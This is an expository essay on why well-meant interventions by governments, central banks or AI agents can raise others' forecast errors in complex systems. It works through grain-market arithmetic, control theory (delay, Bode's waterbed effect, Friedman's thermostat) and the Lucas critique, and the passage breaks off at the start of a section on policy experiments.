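# Why well-meant interventions by powerful agents can make complex systems harder to predict

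## What it means for an intervention to make outcomes harder to predict

The members of economies, ecosystems and financial markets respond to one another. Central banks, fishery managers and large trading firms try to steer these systems, and capable AI agents may come to do so too. Anyone forecasting next year's prices or fish stocks then also has to forecast what these actors will do and how everyone else will respond. This suggests that an actor who means well and succeeds in making a system calmer can still make its outcomes harder for others to predict.

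An intervention can make outcomes harder to predict, but not every intervention does. The worked example below includes cases where the effect vanishes or reverses. The interesting problem is finding the conditions under which it occurs.

### Systems, interveners and forecasters

Researchers have no standard definition of a complex system. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places such systems between a clock, which is predictable because its parts interact simply, and a roll of the dice, which is unpredictable. In a complex adaptive system, the members also change their behaviour in response to what happens. Their adaptations influence one another, producing outcomes that "no single agent controls or predicts" (*Modelling cultural evolution*, 2026). *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) lists five features of these systems. The two that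 matter most here are feedback loops and members who adapt strategically. The others are effects out of proportion to their causes, patterns that exist only at the level of the whole system, and past events that rule out some futures.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as occurring when a system's output returns as part of its input, which can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. Gershenson and Heylighen point out in *How can we think the complex?* that share prices show both kinds at once. A higher price puts off some buyers, which pulls the price back down, but it also attracts speculators who expect the price to rise further. If the delays in the two loops vary, an observer cannot tell whether the damping will arrive before the amplification has become strong.

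A controller who reacts quickly to deviations can hold a variable near its target without understanding what caused them. The controller can therefore steer a system without being able to forecast it well, let alone enabling bystanders to forecast it.

Here, an intervener is an actor that can change a system's outcome and is trying to do so. A forecaster is anyone else who tries to predict that outcome, such as a household, a firm, a regulator, or another AI agent. The intervener has benign intent if it wants an outcome that forecasters also want, such as stable prices. Benign intent concerns only the goal, so forecasters may share it completely and still not know what the intervener has observed, how strongly it will respond, or whether it will act this month.

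More intelligent agents do not necessarily make a system harder to predict, so the argument needs a measure of predictability. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026), a review of social simulation, states that a system grows more complex as its individual agents grow more intelligent. Its example is land combat, which has few agents, all of them clever, and is hard to predict. But complexity is not the same as forecast error, and clever traders who all settle on the same price may be easier to forecast than foolish ones.

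### Volatility is one thing, forecast error another

Volatility is how much an outcome varies over time, whether or not anyone can foresee the variation. Forecast error variance is the average squared error of the best forecast a given forecaster can make with what it knows. The tide is highly volatile, but a printed table predicts it well. Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, call the two concepts "very different". They give the example of inflation, where the overall variance measures how variable inflation is, while the variance of the forecast error measures how uncertain people are about it.

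*Measuring Uncertainty* (Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng, 2013) estimated macroeconomic uncertainty from the errors in the best forecasts its authors could make of 132 monthly American series, using hundreds of economic and financial indicators. Earlier work had used jumps in stock market volatility as a proxy for uncertainty and had identified 17 episodes. The new measure identified three, around the recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09. During most periods of stock market turbulence, the economy as a whole was about as predictable as usual.

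Even forecast errors can support opposite conclusions about predictability, depending on whether they are measured alone or against those of a simple model. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2006) compared 1970–1983 with 1984–2004. A simple model that used only past inflation had a typical one-year-ahead error of 1.89 percentage points in the early period and 0.62 in the later one, so by that measure forecasting had become much easier. Adding unemployment to the model reduced its mean squared error by 12 percent in the early period but increased it by 48 percent in the later one, even though the typical error of the model with unemployment had also more than halved between the periods. The paper cautions that sampling error in such comparisons is large.

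Whether an outcome has become harder to predict depends on who is predicting it and which feature of it they are predicting. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, define unpredictability relative to a set of information, so the same event can be unpredictable for one person and predictable for another. Diebold and Kilian add the time horizon and the kind of error that the forecaster cares about. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example in which the feature matters: a weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves but can foresee that it will win.

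### A worked example with one intervener

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the price in a grain market departs from its usual level for two independent reasons, the harvest (a) and the weather on market day (b), so the outcome is a + b. Both effects average zero, with variance 9 for the harvest and 1 for the weather. Local merchants know the harvest exactly but know nothing about the weather.

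Variances of independent causes add, so volatility is 10. The merchants' best forecast is a, which leaves an error of b with variance 1, so they foresee nine tenths of the variation.

Now a government with a grain reserve decides to keep the price near its usual level, which the merchants want too. It learns about the harvest from a survey that shows a + n, where n is survey error with variance 4, independent of everything else. The government should not offset the whole survey figure, because part of it is error. The harvest accounts for 9 of the 13 units of variance in the survey, so the best estimate of a is 9/13 of what the survey shows, and the government buys or sells enough grain to cancel that amount. The fraction 9/13 is its gain, meaning how strongly it responds to a given deviation. The outcome becomes

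a + b − (9/13)(a + n) = (4/13)a − (9/13)n + b

and its volatility is (16/169) × 9 + (81/169) × 4 + 1 = 0.85 + 1.92 + 1 = 3.77. The government has removed more than three fifths of the variation, and with this survey no other gain would have done better. How the merchants fare depends on what they know about it.

| What the merchants know | Their forecast | Their error | Forecast error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
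| No intervention takes place | a | b | 1 |
| Covert: they do not know of the intervention | a | b − (9/13)(a + n) | 1 + (81/169) × 13 = 7.23 |
| They know the rule but not the action | (4/13)a | b − (9/13)n | 1 + (81/169) × 4 = 2.92 |
| The government announces the action | a − (9/13)(a + n) | b | 1 |

In the covert case, the merchants still predict a, so they miss both the weather and the entire purchase or sale. The survey figure has variance 9 + 4 = 13, and the government acts on 9/13 of it. The intervention therefore adds (9/13)² × 13 = 6.23 to the merchants' error variance, on top of the 1 from weather, for a total of 7.23.

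Merchants who know the policy rule, the systematic relation between what the government observes and what it does, can forecast much better. They know a, so they can work out that the government will on average cancel 9/13 of it and leave 4/13. They cannot work out the survey error, which adds 81/169 of 4, or 1.92, and brings the total to 2.92. If the government announces the size of the purchase or sale before the merchants forecast, they can subtract it, and the only uncertainty left is the weather.

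The middle case is the one that supports the claim. The price is much steadier than before, as everyone wanted, and nobody has been deceived, yet the merchants' error variance has nearly tripled. This is because the government replaced variation that the merchants could foresee with a smaller amount that they could not.

Even here, the effect on predictability depends heavily on who is predicting. A visiting buyer who knows nothing of the harvest and always predicts the usual price had an error variance of 10 before the intervention and has 3.77 after it. With its survey, the government can forecast the price with an error variance of 3.77 whether or not it intervenes. The merchants in the covert case would predict better if they ignored the harvest and always predicted the usual price, as the visitor does.

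The choice of measure also matters. Diebold and Kilian describe an older measure, due to Granger and Newbold, which is one minus the ratio of error variance to total variance. The merchants score 0.90 at first, 0.23 once the rule is known, and 0.73 once the action is announced. The last score is lower than the first even though their error is the same, because there is less variation to explain. Similarly, in Stock and Watson's data, American inflation became easier to forecast by one measure and harder by another. Such disagreements are a reason to prefer the plain error variance.

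### What the merchants can learn from new data

A covert intervener does not stay hidden from the data. Suppose the merchants keep a record of harvests and prices and re-estimate the relation between them. Before the intervention one unit of harvest effect moved the price by one unit; now it moves it by 4/13. If the merchants currently believe that the number is c, their error variance is

2.92 + 9(c − 4/13)²

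With the old belief, c = 1, the second term is 4.31 and the total error variance is 7.23. If the merchants pool equal numbers of old and new seasons, their estimate of c settles midway between 1 and 4/13, and the error variance is about 4.00. As new seasons make up more of the pool, the error variance approaches 2.92. It cannot go lower, because the survey error is new each season and the merchants cannot predict it from their records.

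Of the 7.23, 1 comes from the weather, 1.92 from the survey error and 4.31 from an outdated belief. Learning can reduce only the last of these. Hendry and Mizon prove more generally that a forecaster with less information makes less accurate forecasts that are still right on average, whereas an unanticipated shift in the process makes the old forecasts systematically wrong. They add that a statistician can often model the shift once it has happened. Which of the two harms forecasts more in practice is an empirical question, but *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* names structural breaks, rather than limited information, as the main problem for economic forecasters.

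This learning depends on the rule staying the same. If the government closes its reserve without announcing it after the merchants have learned the 4/13, their error variance rises to 1 + 4.31 = 5.31. For merchants who had never updated, it would return to 1.

### Four channels

The example contains two of the channels through which an intervention can raise forecast error, and small extensions of it bring out two more.

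Policy noise is the part of an intervener's action that others cannot infer from its rule and public information. Here it is the 1.92. It can come from survey error, private judgement or an unannounced change of priorities. In the model of *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023), forecast error variance rises with noise in what the forecasting agents themselves observe. In the grain market, the noise is in the government's survey and reaches the merchants through the government's actions. Its contribution peaks at 2.25, when the survey error has the same variance as the harvest effect. It is zero with a perfect survey and small with a very inaccurate one, because a sensible government would barely act on such a survey.

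The 4.31 arises because forecasters rely on statistical regularities, and an intervener who acts on the same variables changes those regularities. The Lucas critique in economics describes a closely related problem. When the intervention is covert, a more skilled intervener makes the problem worse. A government with a perfect survey would cancel the harvest effect entirely, and merchants who still predicted *a* would have an error variance of 10.

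People may also change their behavior because they expect an intervention. So far, the merchants have only made forecasts. Suppose they also decide how much grain to store, and store less because they expect the government to step in after a bad harvest. With smaller private stocks, the weather on market day affects the price more. If this raises the variance of b from 1 to 2, every figure in the last column for an intervention that the merchants know about rises by 1, including the figure for an announced action. Being open about the intervention does not prevent this effect and may increase it, since people can only react to what they expect.

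Many sources report such reactions. Paz, who studies student dropout, describes students choosing their course loads to satisfy rules on regular progress. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that AI regulation changes incentives and that firms learn to optimise for the regulator's categories. Both works are mainly conceptual on this point, and neither measures forecast error. The unintended consequences they describe may still be predictable, since a side effect that occurs every time is easy to forecast.

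The last way interventions can make outcomes harder to predict is by colliding with each other. When several agents intervene, each has to forecast what the others will do. If two governments each cancelled 9/13 of the same harvest effect, for example, together they would cancel more than all of it. Announcing an intervention helps only if the others have time to adjust and their adjustments do not set off further adjustments.

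None of the four channels guarantees a net loss of predictability. If the government could see the weather and cancel its effect instead, the merchants' error variance would fall from 1 to 0. The effect on predictability therefore depends largely on whether an intervener removes variation that others could already foresee or variation they could not.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

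Theory can establish that a channel exists and how its size depends on the assumptions, as the arithmetic above does for policy noise and broken relations, but it can't establish how often real systems meet those assumptions. Xu and colleagues argue that fitting a past event shows only that a model may be right, and that a correct prediction is much stronger support.

In an experiment, the researcher knows the true rule, can reveal it to some participants and hide it from others, and can compare the two groups' errors directly. This makes experiments especially useful for studying broken relations and anticipatory reactions. However, experimental systems are small and short-lived, the stakes are low, and participants may not behave as central bankers or fishing fleets do.

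Observational records cover real stakes and long time spans, but interventions happen alongside other changes, so their effects are hard to isolate. Jurado and colleagues found that the American economy is less predictable in recessions, but said their results do not establish whether uncertainty causes the recessions or follows from them. Policy noise is particularly hard to observe because an outsider who has misjudged the policy rule will mistake part of it for noise.

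Case reports can show who acted, in what order and on what information. When fast-moving interveners collide, this may be the only evidence there is. But case reports are a poor guide to how often such collisions happen, because people investigate crashes and rarely write up cases in which several interveners acted in the same market and nothing happened.

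## Control theory: correcting a system that does not anticipate the correction

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system near a target by measuring its output and correcting it. A furnace or an aircraft responds to a controller's corrections but, unlike people in an economy, does not change its behaviour in anticipation of them. Studying such systems therefore shows the trouble that an intervention can cause even when nothing anticipates it. From the 1950s, economists used similar mathematics to ask whether governments could smooth out booms and recessions.

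### Friedman's condition for a stabilising policy

In a 1953 essay, "The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability", the American economist Milton Friedman worked out when a policy makes an economy steadier. Let X be the amount by which national income would depart from its target without the policy, and let Y be the amount that the policy adds. Income then departs from its target by X + Y, and the variance of that sum is

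var(X + Y) = σX² + σY² + 2ρσXσY

Here σX and σY are the standard deviations of X and Y, and ρ is the correlation between them. The policy always adds σY². Only the last term can offset this, and it is negative when the policy tends to push against the deviation. Volatility therefore falls only if ρ is below −σY/(2σX).

If σX and σY are both 10, the policy needs a correlation below −0.5 to reduce the variance. At −0.3, it raises the variance from 100 to 140, even though it pushes in the right direction about 60 percent of the time if X and Y follow bell curves. A policy half that size with a correlation of −0.5 lowers the variance to 75, the lowest possible at that correlation. In general, the best size is σY = −ρσX, which removes a share ρ² of the variance. The grain-reserve government passes Friedman's test easily, with a correlation of −0.79 when it needed one below −0.39.

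A well-meaning government could end up with a weak correlation because it acts late. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (Okun, 1972) quotes the three lags that Friedman listed: the time it takes to recognise that action is needed, the time to act, and the time before the action has an effect. *Milton Friedman's economics and political economy* (Palley, 2014) reproduces an earlier passage, from 1948, in which Friedman presumed that discretionary actions would have longer lags than automatic ones, such as the fall in tax revenue during a recession, and would therefore destabilise more often.

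How much a lag matters depends on how long deviations last. If a government exactly cancels last quarter's deviation, then σY equals σX and ρ is minus the correlation between one quarter's deviation and the next. The policy helps only if that correlation is above 0.5. Economists who discussed Okun's paper disagreed on roughly this point. Leonall Andersen said policy should not respond to purely random shocks. Robert Solow replied that the shocks in the St. Louis model, which Okun had used, did not disappear after a quarter, because each one moved the economy to a new level from which the next one started. The model was a small set of equations linking spending to money growth and the government budget. In Okun's exercise with it, a simple rule that responded to last quarter's shortfall in spending growth did substantially better than steady money growth. Because the model's shocks persist,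 the rule would help less in an economy with more short-lived shocks.

Friedman's formula describes volatility, and a policy that passes his test can still make forecasting harder, as in the grain market. A forecaster who could foresee X exactly made no errors before the policy. Afterwards, even with full knowledge of the policy rule, the forecaster cannot predict the part of Y that is unrelated to X, so the errors have variance σY²(1 − ρ²). For the policy that lowered volatility from 100 to 75, this variance is 18.75.

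### How strongly to act when the effect is uncertain

In Friedman's formula, the intervener may act at the wrong time or by the wrong amount. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied an intervener who does not know how large an effect its action will have. Suppose income is 10 below target, and each unit of action raises it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the government acts by an amount A, the expected squared distance from the target is

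(10 − A)² + 0.25A²

The first term is the square of the gap that the government expects to leave open. The second is the variance that the action adds, which grows with the square of the action. Doing nothing gives an expected loss of 100. Acting by 10 closes the gap on average and gives an expected loss of 25, while acting by 8 gives 4 + 16 = 20, the lowest possible value.

Okun gives the general rule, which is to close a fraction 1/(1 + V²) of the expected gap, where V is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its average. The derivation assumes that the loss is the squared distance from the target, that the government has one instrument, and that its uncertainty about the instrument is independent of its uncertainty about the economy. In the example, V is 0.5, so the government should close four fifths of the gap. In his comment on Okun's paper, Brainard said he would want to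 double the estimated standard errors in any model, including his own. That would raise V to 1 and cut the recommended action to half the gap.

Only uncertainty about the effect of the action calls for this caution. If the government is unsure only about where the economy is heading, and its actions do not affect the size of the forecast error, it should act as if its best forecast were certain. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England study, draws the same distinction and adds that the analysis takes the structure of the model as known. Brainard's V does not measure the uncertainty a central bank faces when it has the wrong model altogether.

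In this example, the government's action makes the outcome much better but less predictable. At first everyone knows that income will be 10 below target, so the forecast error variance is zero. After the government takes action expected to raise income by 8, everyone expects a gap of 2, with an error variance of 16. An announcement would not help forecasters as it did in the grain market, because the government does not know exactly what effect its action will have either.

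Using several instruments can reduce this loss. If the government has two instruments with the same average effect and independent errors, and uses them equally, the best total action rises from 8 to about 8.9 and the expected loss falls from 20 to about 11. Okun made this argument for combining tax and monetary policy. Brainard replied that a private economy that is unusually sensitive to one instrument is probably also sensitive to the other. The errors would then not be independent, and combining the instruments would reduce the loss by less.

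Other work finds that uncertainty can justify stronger action. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), extended Brainard's analysis to several periods using a small model of the Australian economy. Uncertainty about the model's parameters led to a stronger response after most types of shock, mainly because the central bank did not know how long shocks would last. When an unknown fraction of a deviation carries over into the next period, uncertainty about that period grows with the square of the deviation, so reducing the deviation now reduces the uncertainty. Edward Prescott, whose work Okun describes, gave another reason for larger actions: a large change in policy provides more information about the policy's effects. But adding periods does not always reverse Brainard's result. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic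 Brainard Model* also uses a dynamic model and finds that gradual adjustment is best. The Australian paper reports that Alan Blinder, a former central banker, considered Brainard's principle "extremely wise" while admitting that it was not robust. Because the right strength of response depends on which parameters are uncertain, the principle is best read as a warning about the risks of large actions.

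### Corrections that arrive late

Delay can make a sensible correction cause oscillation. Let x(t) be a system's deviation from its target in period t, and suppose that a deviation persists until someone corrects it. If an intervener sees the current deviation and removes a fraction k of it, called the gain, then x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t). With k = 1, the deviation vanishes in one period, and any other k between 0 and 2 shrinks it toward zero over time.

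Now suppose the intervener sees only the previous period's figure:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Without delay, k = 1 was the ideal gain. With the delay, and a deviation of 10 in each of the first two periods, it makes the deviation repeat the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 forever. In the third period the system is on target, but the intervener is still responding to the deviation of 10 from the second period and pushes the system below target.

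Substituting a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0, which shows what happens at other gains. For k up to 1/4, both roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the deviation dies out without oscillating. Between 1/4 and 1, the system overshoots, but the swings shrink by a factor of √k each period. Above 1, the swings grow without limit. If two interveners respond to the same deviation with gains of 0.6 each, the total is 1.2 and the swings grow, although they would shrink if either intervener acted alone.

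Without new shocks, anyone who knows k and the last two values can calculate every future value exactly. If an independent shock with variance 1 hits the system each period, the variance of the deviations is 2.4 at k = 0.5 and 7.3 at k = 0.9. A forecaster who knows the rule still has a one-period error variance of 1 in both cases, because only the new shock is unpredictable. If the intervention is covert and the forecaster expects each deviation to persist, the error variance is 1.6 at k = 0.5 and 6.9 at k = 0.9.

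At longer horizons, instability makes even the informed forecaster less accurate. Without any correction, the error variance grows in proportion to the number of periods ahead, but with k above 1 it grows exponentially.

*What Can Stabilization Policy Achieve?* (Gordon, 1978) describes an analysis by Stanley Fischer and Phillip Cooper, which found that, counterintuitively, long lags called for a more active government policy, one that responded to how fast the economy was moving as well as to its current state. If the length of the lag is known, a government can extrapolate to when its action will take effect. Variable lags were the main obstacle, and could make steady money growth the better policy. Gordon also doubted that lags were as variable as critics supposed. In four American episodes after the Korean War, he found that recessions began between six and ten months after monetary policy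 was tightest, with an average of 8.5 months. But four episodes are few, and the lag to the start of a recession is only one of the lags that matter.

Sometimes the outcome stays stable while the intervener's actions grow larger and larger. Okun describes work by William Poole and Robert Holbrook on this problem, which they called instrument instability. Suppose each unit of government action raises income by 1 now and by 1.5 in the next period. To offset a single shock that raises income by 10, the government acts by −10. That action lowers income by 15 in the next period, so the government acts by +15, then by −22.5, and so on. Income stays on target, but interest rates or taxes become much harder to forecast. Okun thought governments could avoid this in practice by aiming to hit the target over nine months instead of every quarter.

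### What a delayed controller cannot remove

In the example with delayed corrections, the informed forecaster's error one period ahead was 1 whatever the gain. This follows from a general limit on feedback that the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered. It starts from the fact that any irregular disturbance is a mixture of slow and fast waves. A linear feedback loop multiplies each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency ω. Engineers call this factor the sensitivity and write its size as |S(ω)|. The loop suppresses waves for which it is below 1 and amplifies those for which it is above 1. If neither the system nor the controller runs away when left alone, the loop they form is stable, and each correction takes at least one period to have an effect, then

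(1/2π) ∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from −π to π. The logarithm is negative for every wave that the loop suppresses, so it has to be positive for some other wave. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that each period's outcome is the new disturbance minus 0.9 times the last outcome. This loop shrinks a very slow disturbance to 53 percent of its size, but it multiplies by ten a disturbance that changes sign every period.

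Andrey Kolmogorov's formula for prediction error connects this to forecasting. A process's spectrum records how much of its variance comes from each frequency. With suitable scaling, the ordinary average of the spectrum is the process's volatility. Kolmogorov found that the error variance of the best linear forecast one period ahead, based on the whole past of the process, is the geometric average instead:

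σ² = exp[(1/2π) ∫ ln f(ω) dω]

where f(ω) is the spectrum. The loop multiplies the spectrum by |S(ω)|². This adds 2 ln|S(ω)| to its logarithm at each frequency, and by Bode's integral these additions average to zero. The one-period forecast error variance is therefore the same with the controller as without it.

A crude example has two equally wide frequency bands, with a spectrum of 4 in the slow band and 1 in the fast one. Volatility is the ordinary average, 2.5, and the one-period forecast error variance is the geometric average, 2. A feedback loop that halves the spectrum in the slow band and doubles it in the fast band leaves it at 2 in both. Volatility falls to 2, but the forecast error variance stays at 2, so the controller has removed only variation that people could have predicted from the past.

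The result requires all of the following:

- The system and the controller are linear, their parameters stay fixed, and neither of them, nor the loop they form, is unstable.
- At least one period passes between a measurement and the effect of the response to it.
- The controller acts only on past outcomes and adds no noise of its own.
- The disturbances keep the same statistical pattern over time, and the control does not change that pattern.
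- The forecaster knows how the loop works, sees all past outcomes and nothing else, and predicts one period ahead.

If the disturbances are Gaussian, meaning that they follow bell curves, no nonlinear forecast can do better either.

The next table compares the errors at different horizons. The persistent disturbance keeps 80 percent of its value from one period to the next, while the short-lived one is new each period. Each shock has variance 1. In the last row, the controller subtracts 0.9 times the most recent outcome, as in the waterbed example.

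| Disturbance and control | Error variance, one period ahead | Two periods ahead | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent, no control | 1 | 1.64 | 2.78 |
| Persistent, best control with a one-period delay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistent, best control with a two-period delay | 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Short-lived, no control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short-lived, with a strong but late response | 1 | 1.81 | 5.26 |

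A good controller therefore improves forecasts that look further ahead than its own delay, but not shorter ones. The last row shows the case Andersen warned about, in which the controller responds to shocks that have already passed. Such a response increases volatility and makes long-range forecasts worse.

Information theory gives a more general version of the limit. A process's entropy rate is the amount of new uncertainty it produces each period, given its past. *Three laws of feedback systems* (2014) proves that feedback never lowers the entropy rate when the open loop is deterministic, the signals are stationary, and the controller acts only on the past. A companion paper, *Three Laws of Multivariable Feedback Systems* (2014), extends the law to systems with several outcomes. For a Gaussian process, the entropy rate increases with the logarithm of the variance of one-period-ahead forecast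 errors. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) links entropy rates to Bode's integral by showing that, in the linear Gaussian case, the integral of the log sensitivity equals the entropy rate of the output minus that of the disturbance. When the system would be unstable without control, the integral is positive, and the output is harder to predict one step ahead than the disturbance entering the loop.

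Changing the conditions can raise or lower the forecast error. If the controller acts on measurements that contain errors, it adds new noise to the outcome and makes one-period forecasts worse. If it responds within the forecaster's period, it makes them better. For example, a controller that immediately subtracts an amount equal to the remaining deviation halves every shock, which divides the error variance by four. The limit also does not cover forecasters with other sources of information, such as the grain merchants, who knew the harvest.

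### Why good control hides its own effect

A forecaster who needs to know how a loop works will usually try to learn it from data, and successful control makes that difficult. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives a simple model. Each morning the owner of a house measures the outdoor temperature X and sets an amount of cooling C, which is negative when the house needs heat. The indoor temperature is

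Y = X − C + ε₂

where ε₂ is a random fluctuation. To hold the house at 20 degrees on average, the owner sets C = X − 20 + ε₁, where ε₁ comes from careless measurement and adjustment. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = 20 − ε₁ + ε₂

The outdoor temperature has cancelled out. If it has variance 25 and the two errors each have variance 1, the indoor temperature has zero correlation with the outdoor temperature and a correlation of only −0.14 with cooling. Someone who looked at these correlations could conclude that the weather has no effect on the house and that the air conditioning hardly works. Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat, after an analogy Friedman used.

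An observer who records all three temperatures can still work out what cooling does. On days with the same weather, cooling varies only because of the owner's mistakes, and the observer can learn its effect from that variation. A regression of Y on both X and C therefore finds that the two have equal and opposite effects. The better the control, the more data this takes. With 100 days of data and the variances above, the estimated effect of cooling has a standard error of about 0.1, against a true effect of 1. If the owner becomes ten times more precise, the standard error rises to about 1, and getting it back to 0.1 would take about 10,000 days of data. If the owner makes no mistakes at all, C is an exact function of X, and no amount of data will separate their effects. Noise in the policy therefore makes the outcome harder to forecast, but it also lets forecasters learn how the policy works.

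When the intervener responds to the outcome itself, even perfect records may not be enough. Suppose the deviation follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + shock

and the intervener sets u(t) = −K·x(t). The data then reveal only the combination a − bK. If K is 0.5 and each deviation appears to carry over by 0.4, the truth may be that deviations are persistent and the intervention is powerful, with a = 0.9 and b = 1. It may equally be that a = 0.4 and b = 0, so that the intervention does nothing. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a study of electricity demand, states the general result that identification is not feasible with constant feedback and no external signal.

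Both explanations give identical forecasts until the intervention stops. If the first is true but forecasters believe the second, they will then expect 0.4 of each deviation to carry over to the next period, when 0.9 of it will. With shocks of variance 1, the variance of their one-period forecast errors rises from 1 to about 2.3.

Something like this may have happened in American economics. The St. Louis equations implied that government spending and taxes had no effect on total spending over a period as short as a year. If the government had successfully offset private booms and slumps, the equations would have given this result even if its policy was powerful. Gordon reports that critics found fatal statistical flaws in the procedure, and that the estimated effect of fiscal policy rose as more data came in. This fits the thermostat explanation but doesn't establish it, since other statistical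 errors could have had the same result. The weakening link between unemployment and inflation in the United States may be another case.

Engineers address this problem by adding a test signal, a deliberate and known disturbance to the controller's action. If the intervener sets u(t) = −K·x(t) + d(t), where d(t) is random and unrelated to anything else, an observer can estimate b from the relation between d(t) and the next outcome. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves, for a standard class of linear models, that a sufficiently varied test signal always makes the system identifiable. It also finds that no signal is necessary when the controller is complex enough or has enough delay relative to the system. The delayed rule x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1) needs none, because the persistence of the deviation and the response to it appear as separate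 coefficients. An intervener that reacts late may therefore be easier to study, even if it controls the system badly. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out that identifiability also depends on what the observer already knows about the system and the controller, and on which inputs the observer can vary.

Test signals disturb the outcome the controller is meant to keep steady. In an experiment in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a controller drove a robot towards a fixed point while the researchers added random signals. The robot strayed further from its intended path when the standard deviation of the signals was 50 than when it was 10. In the equation above, the signal adds b² times its own variance to the variance of the next outcome. If the intervener keeps the signal secret, all of this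 becomes extra error in forecasts. If it publishes each value beforehand, forecasters can subtract the effect once they have learned b, and they come to understand the system better without lasting harm to their forecasts. A government could do this with a minor tax or interest rate, though people who knew of the test might respond differently than to an ordinary policy change.

### When feedback helps forecasters

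Most people can predict the indoor temperature of a house more accurately if it has a thermostat. With the variances used above, and no heating or cooling, a visitor who knows only the average outdoor temperature has an error variance of 26. In the controlled house, a visitor who knows the owner aims for 20 degrees predicts 20, with an error variance of 2. Someone who has read the outdoor thermometer is in the grain merchants' position and predicts slightly less accurately in the controlled house, with an error variance of 2 instead of 1.

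The visitor's advantage depends on knowing the set point, the temperature the owner wants. If the owner switches between 18 and 22 degrees at random without telling anyone, the visitor's error variance rises from 2 to 6, even though the thermostat works as well as before. Telling visitors the day's setting brings the variance back to 2.

Delay limits what a controller can correct, as it did for the controller in the table. A thermostat acts within minutes, so it can remove most disturbances before they affect a forecast for the evening. An economic policy that takes 8.5 months to work can do little to improve a forecast for next month, but it may still improve one for two years ahead.

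Okun made a similar argument about the economy. President Nixon had complained that businesses and households could not plan while the government kept switching between the accelerator and the brake. Okun answered that a government which reliably pressed the accelerator uphill and the brake downhill would make planning easier. He accepted that guessing the government's next move took businesses effort, but thought that guessing where the economy was heading took more. He offered no measurements of either, and his argument holds only if the government's timing is good enough to meet Friedman's condition.

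## Economic models: steering people who anticipate the intervener

Okun's businesses, unlike a furnace, plan around what they expect the government to do, so a forecaster has to predict their reactions as well as the policy. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s. In their models, anticipation makes some forecasts fail but not others, and it can make an intervener's caution counterproductive.

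### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that governments were choosing policies using equations that would stop working once the policy changed. Households and firms decide how much to spend, hire or charge partly based on what they expect the government to do, and those expectations depend on the policy rule it has been following. The coefficients of an equation fitted to past data therefore reflect people's expectations under the old rule as well as their tastes and technology. A new rule changes the expectations, and therefore the coefficients, even though tastes and technology stay the same. The equation therefore fails when the government uses it to compare its present rule with one it has never tried.

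In the grain market, the relation between harvest and price also changed, but only because the government had started trading, while the merchants behaved as before. In Lucas's argument, private individuals and firms start to behave differently.

The classic example is the Phillips curve, the statistical relation between inflation and unemployment or output, which some economists took for a lasting trade-off that governments could exploit. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, use a version that works well for a small illustration. Some firms set their prices a year ahead, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, those prices are too low, customers buy more, and output rises above its normal level by a percentage called the output gap. With invented numbers, and a random disturbance v of variance 1 added,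 the relation might be

output gap = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation) + v

For decades, the central bank has aimed for inflation of 2 percent and missed by a random amount. Everyone expects 2 percent, so a statistician finds

output gap = 2 × inflation − 4 + v

Someone who knows this year's inflation can use this equation to forecast the output gap with an error variance of 1. The equation also seems to promise that inflation of 3 percent would keep output 2 percent above normal, so the central bank raises its target to 3 percent. In the first year, before anyone has noticed, output does rise by 2 percent on average. After that, people expect 3 percent, and the relation becomes

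output gap = 2 × inflation − 6 + v

Output is back to normal on average, but inflation stays higher. Anyone still using the old equation predicts a gap 2 points too high every year, so their average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. Firms respond to surprises as they did before, and only the equation's constant has changed, because it included the bank's old target.

A forecaster who knows the target can avoid the mistake. Replacing expected inflation with the target gives an equation that holds whether the target is 2 percent, 3 percent or any other figure, and the error variance returns to 1. Lucas similarly concluded that a government that wants to predict how citizens will respond has to share its plans with them. Forecasters can build a known and stable rule into their models, however active the policy is.

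This reply fails if the bank keeps its choices secret. A bank that secretly aimed for 2 percent in some years and 3 percent in others would add policy noise, as the house owner did by changing the thermostat setting unannounced.

Lucas showed that coefficients can shift when policy does, but not that they always shift by much. If few people notice a change of rule, or if it hardly matters to their decisions, the old equation may keep working. But a short test of the new policy can be misleading. In the example, it would have confirmed the old equation, which was still right in the first year.

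### Experiments that people expect the government to use

A government could try a new policy on randomly chosen firms, or at a random time, and measure what happens. Engineers' test signals rest on the same idea. Chemla and Hennessy (2016) argue in *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments* that such evidence is flawed when the people in the experiment make decisions with lasting consequences.

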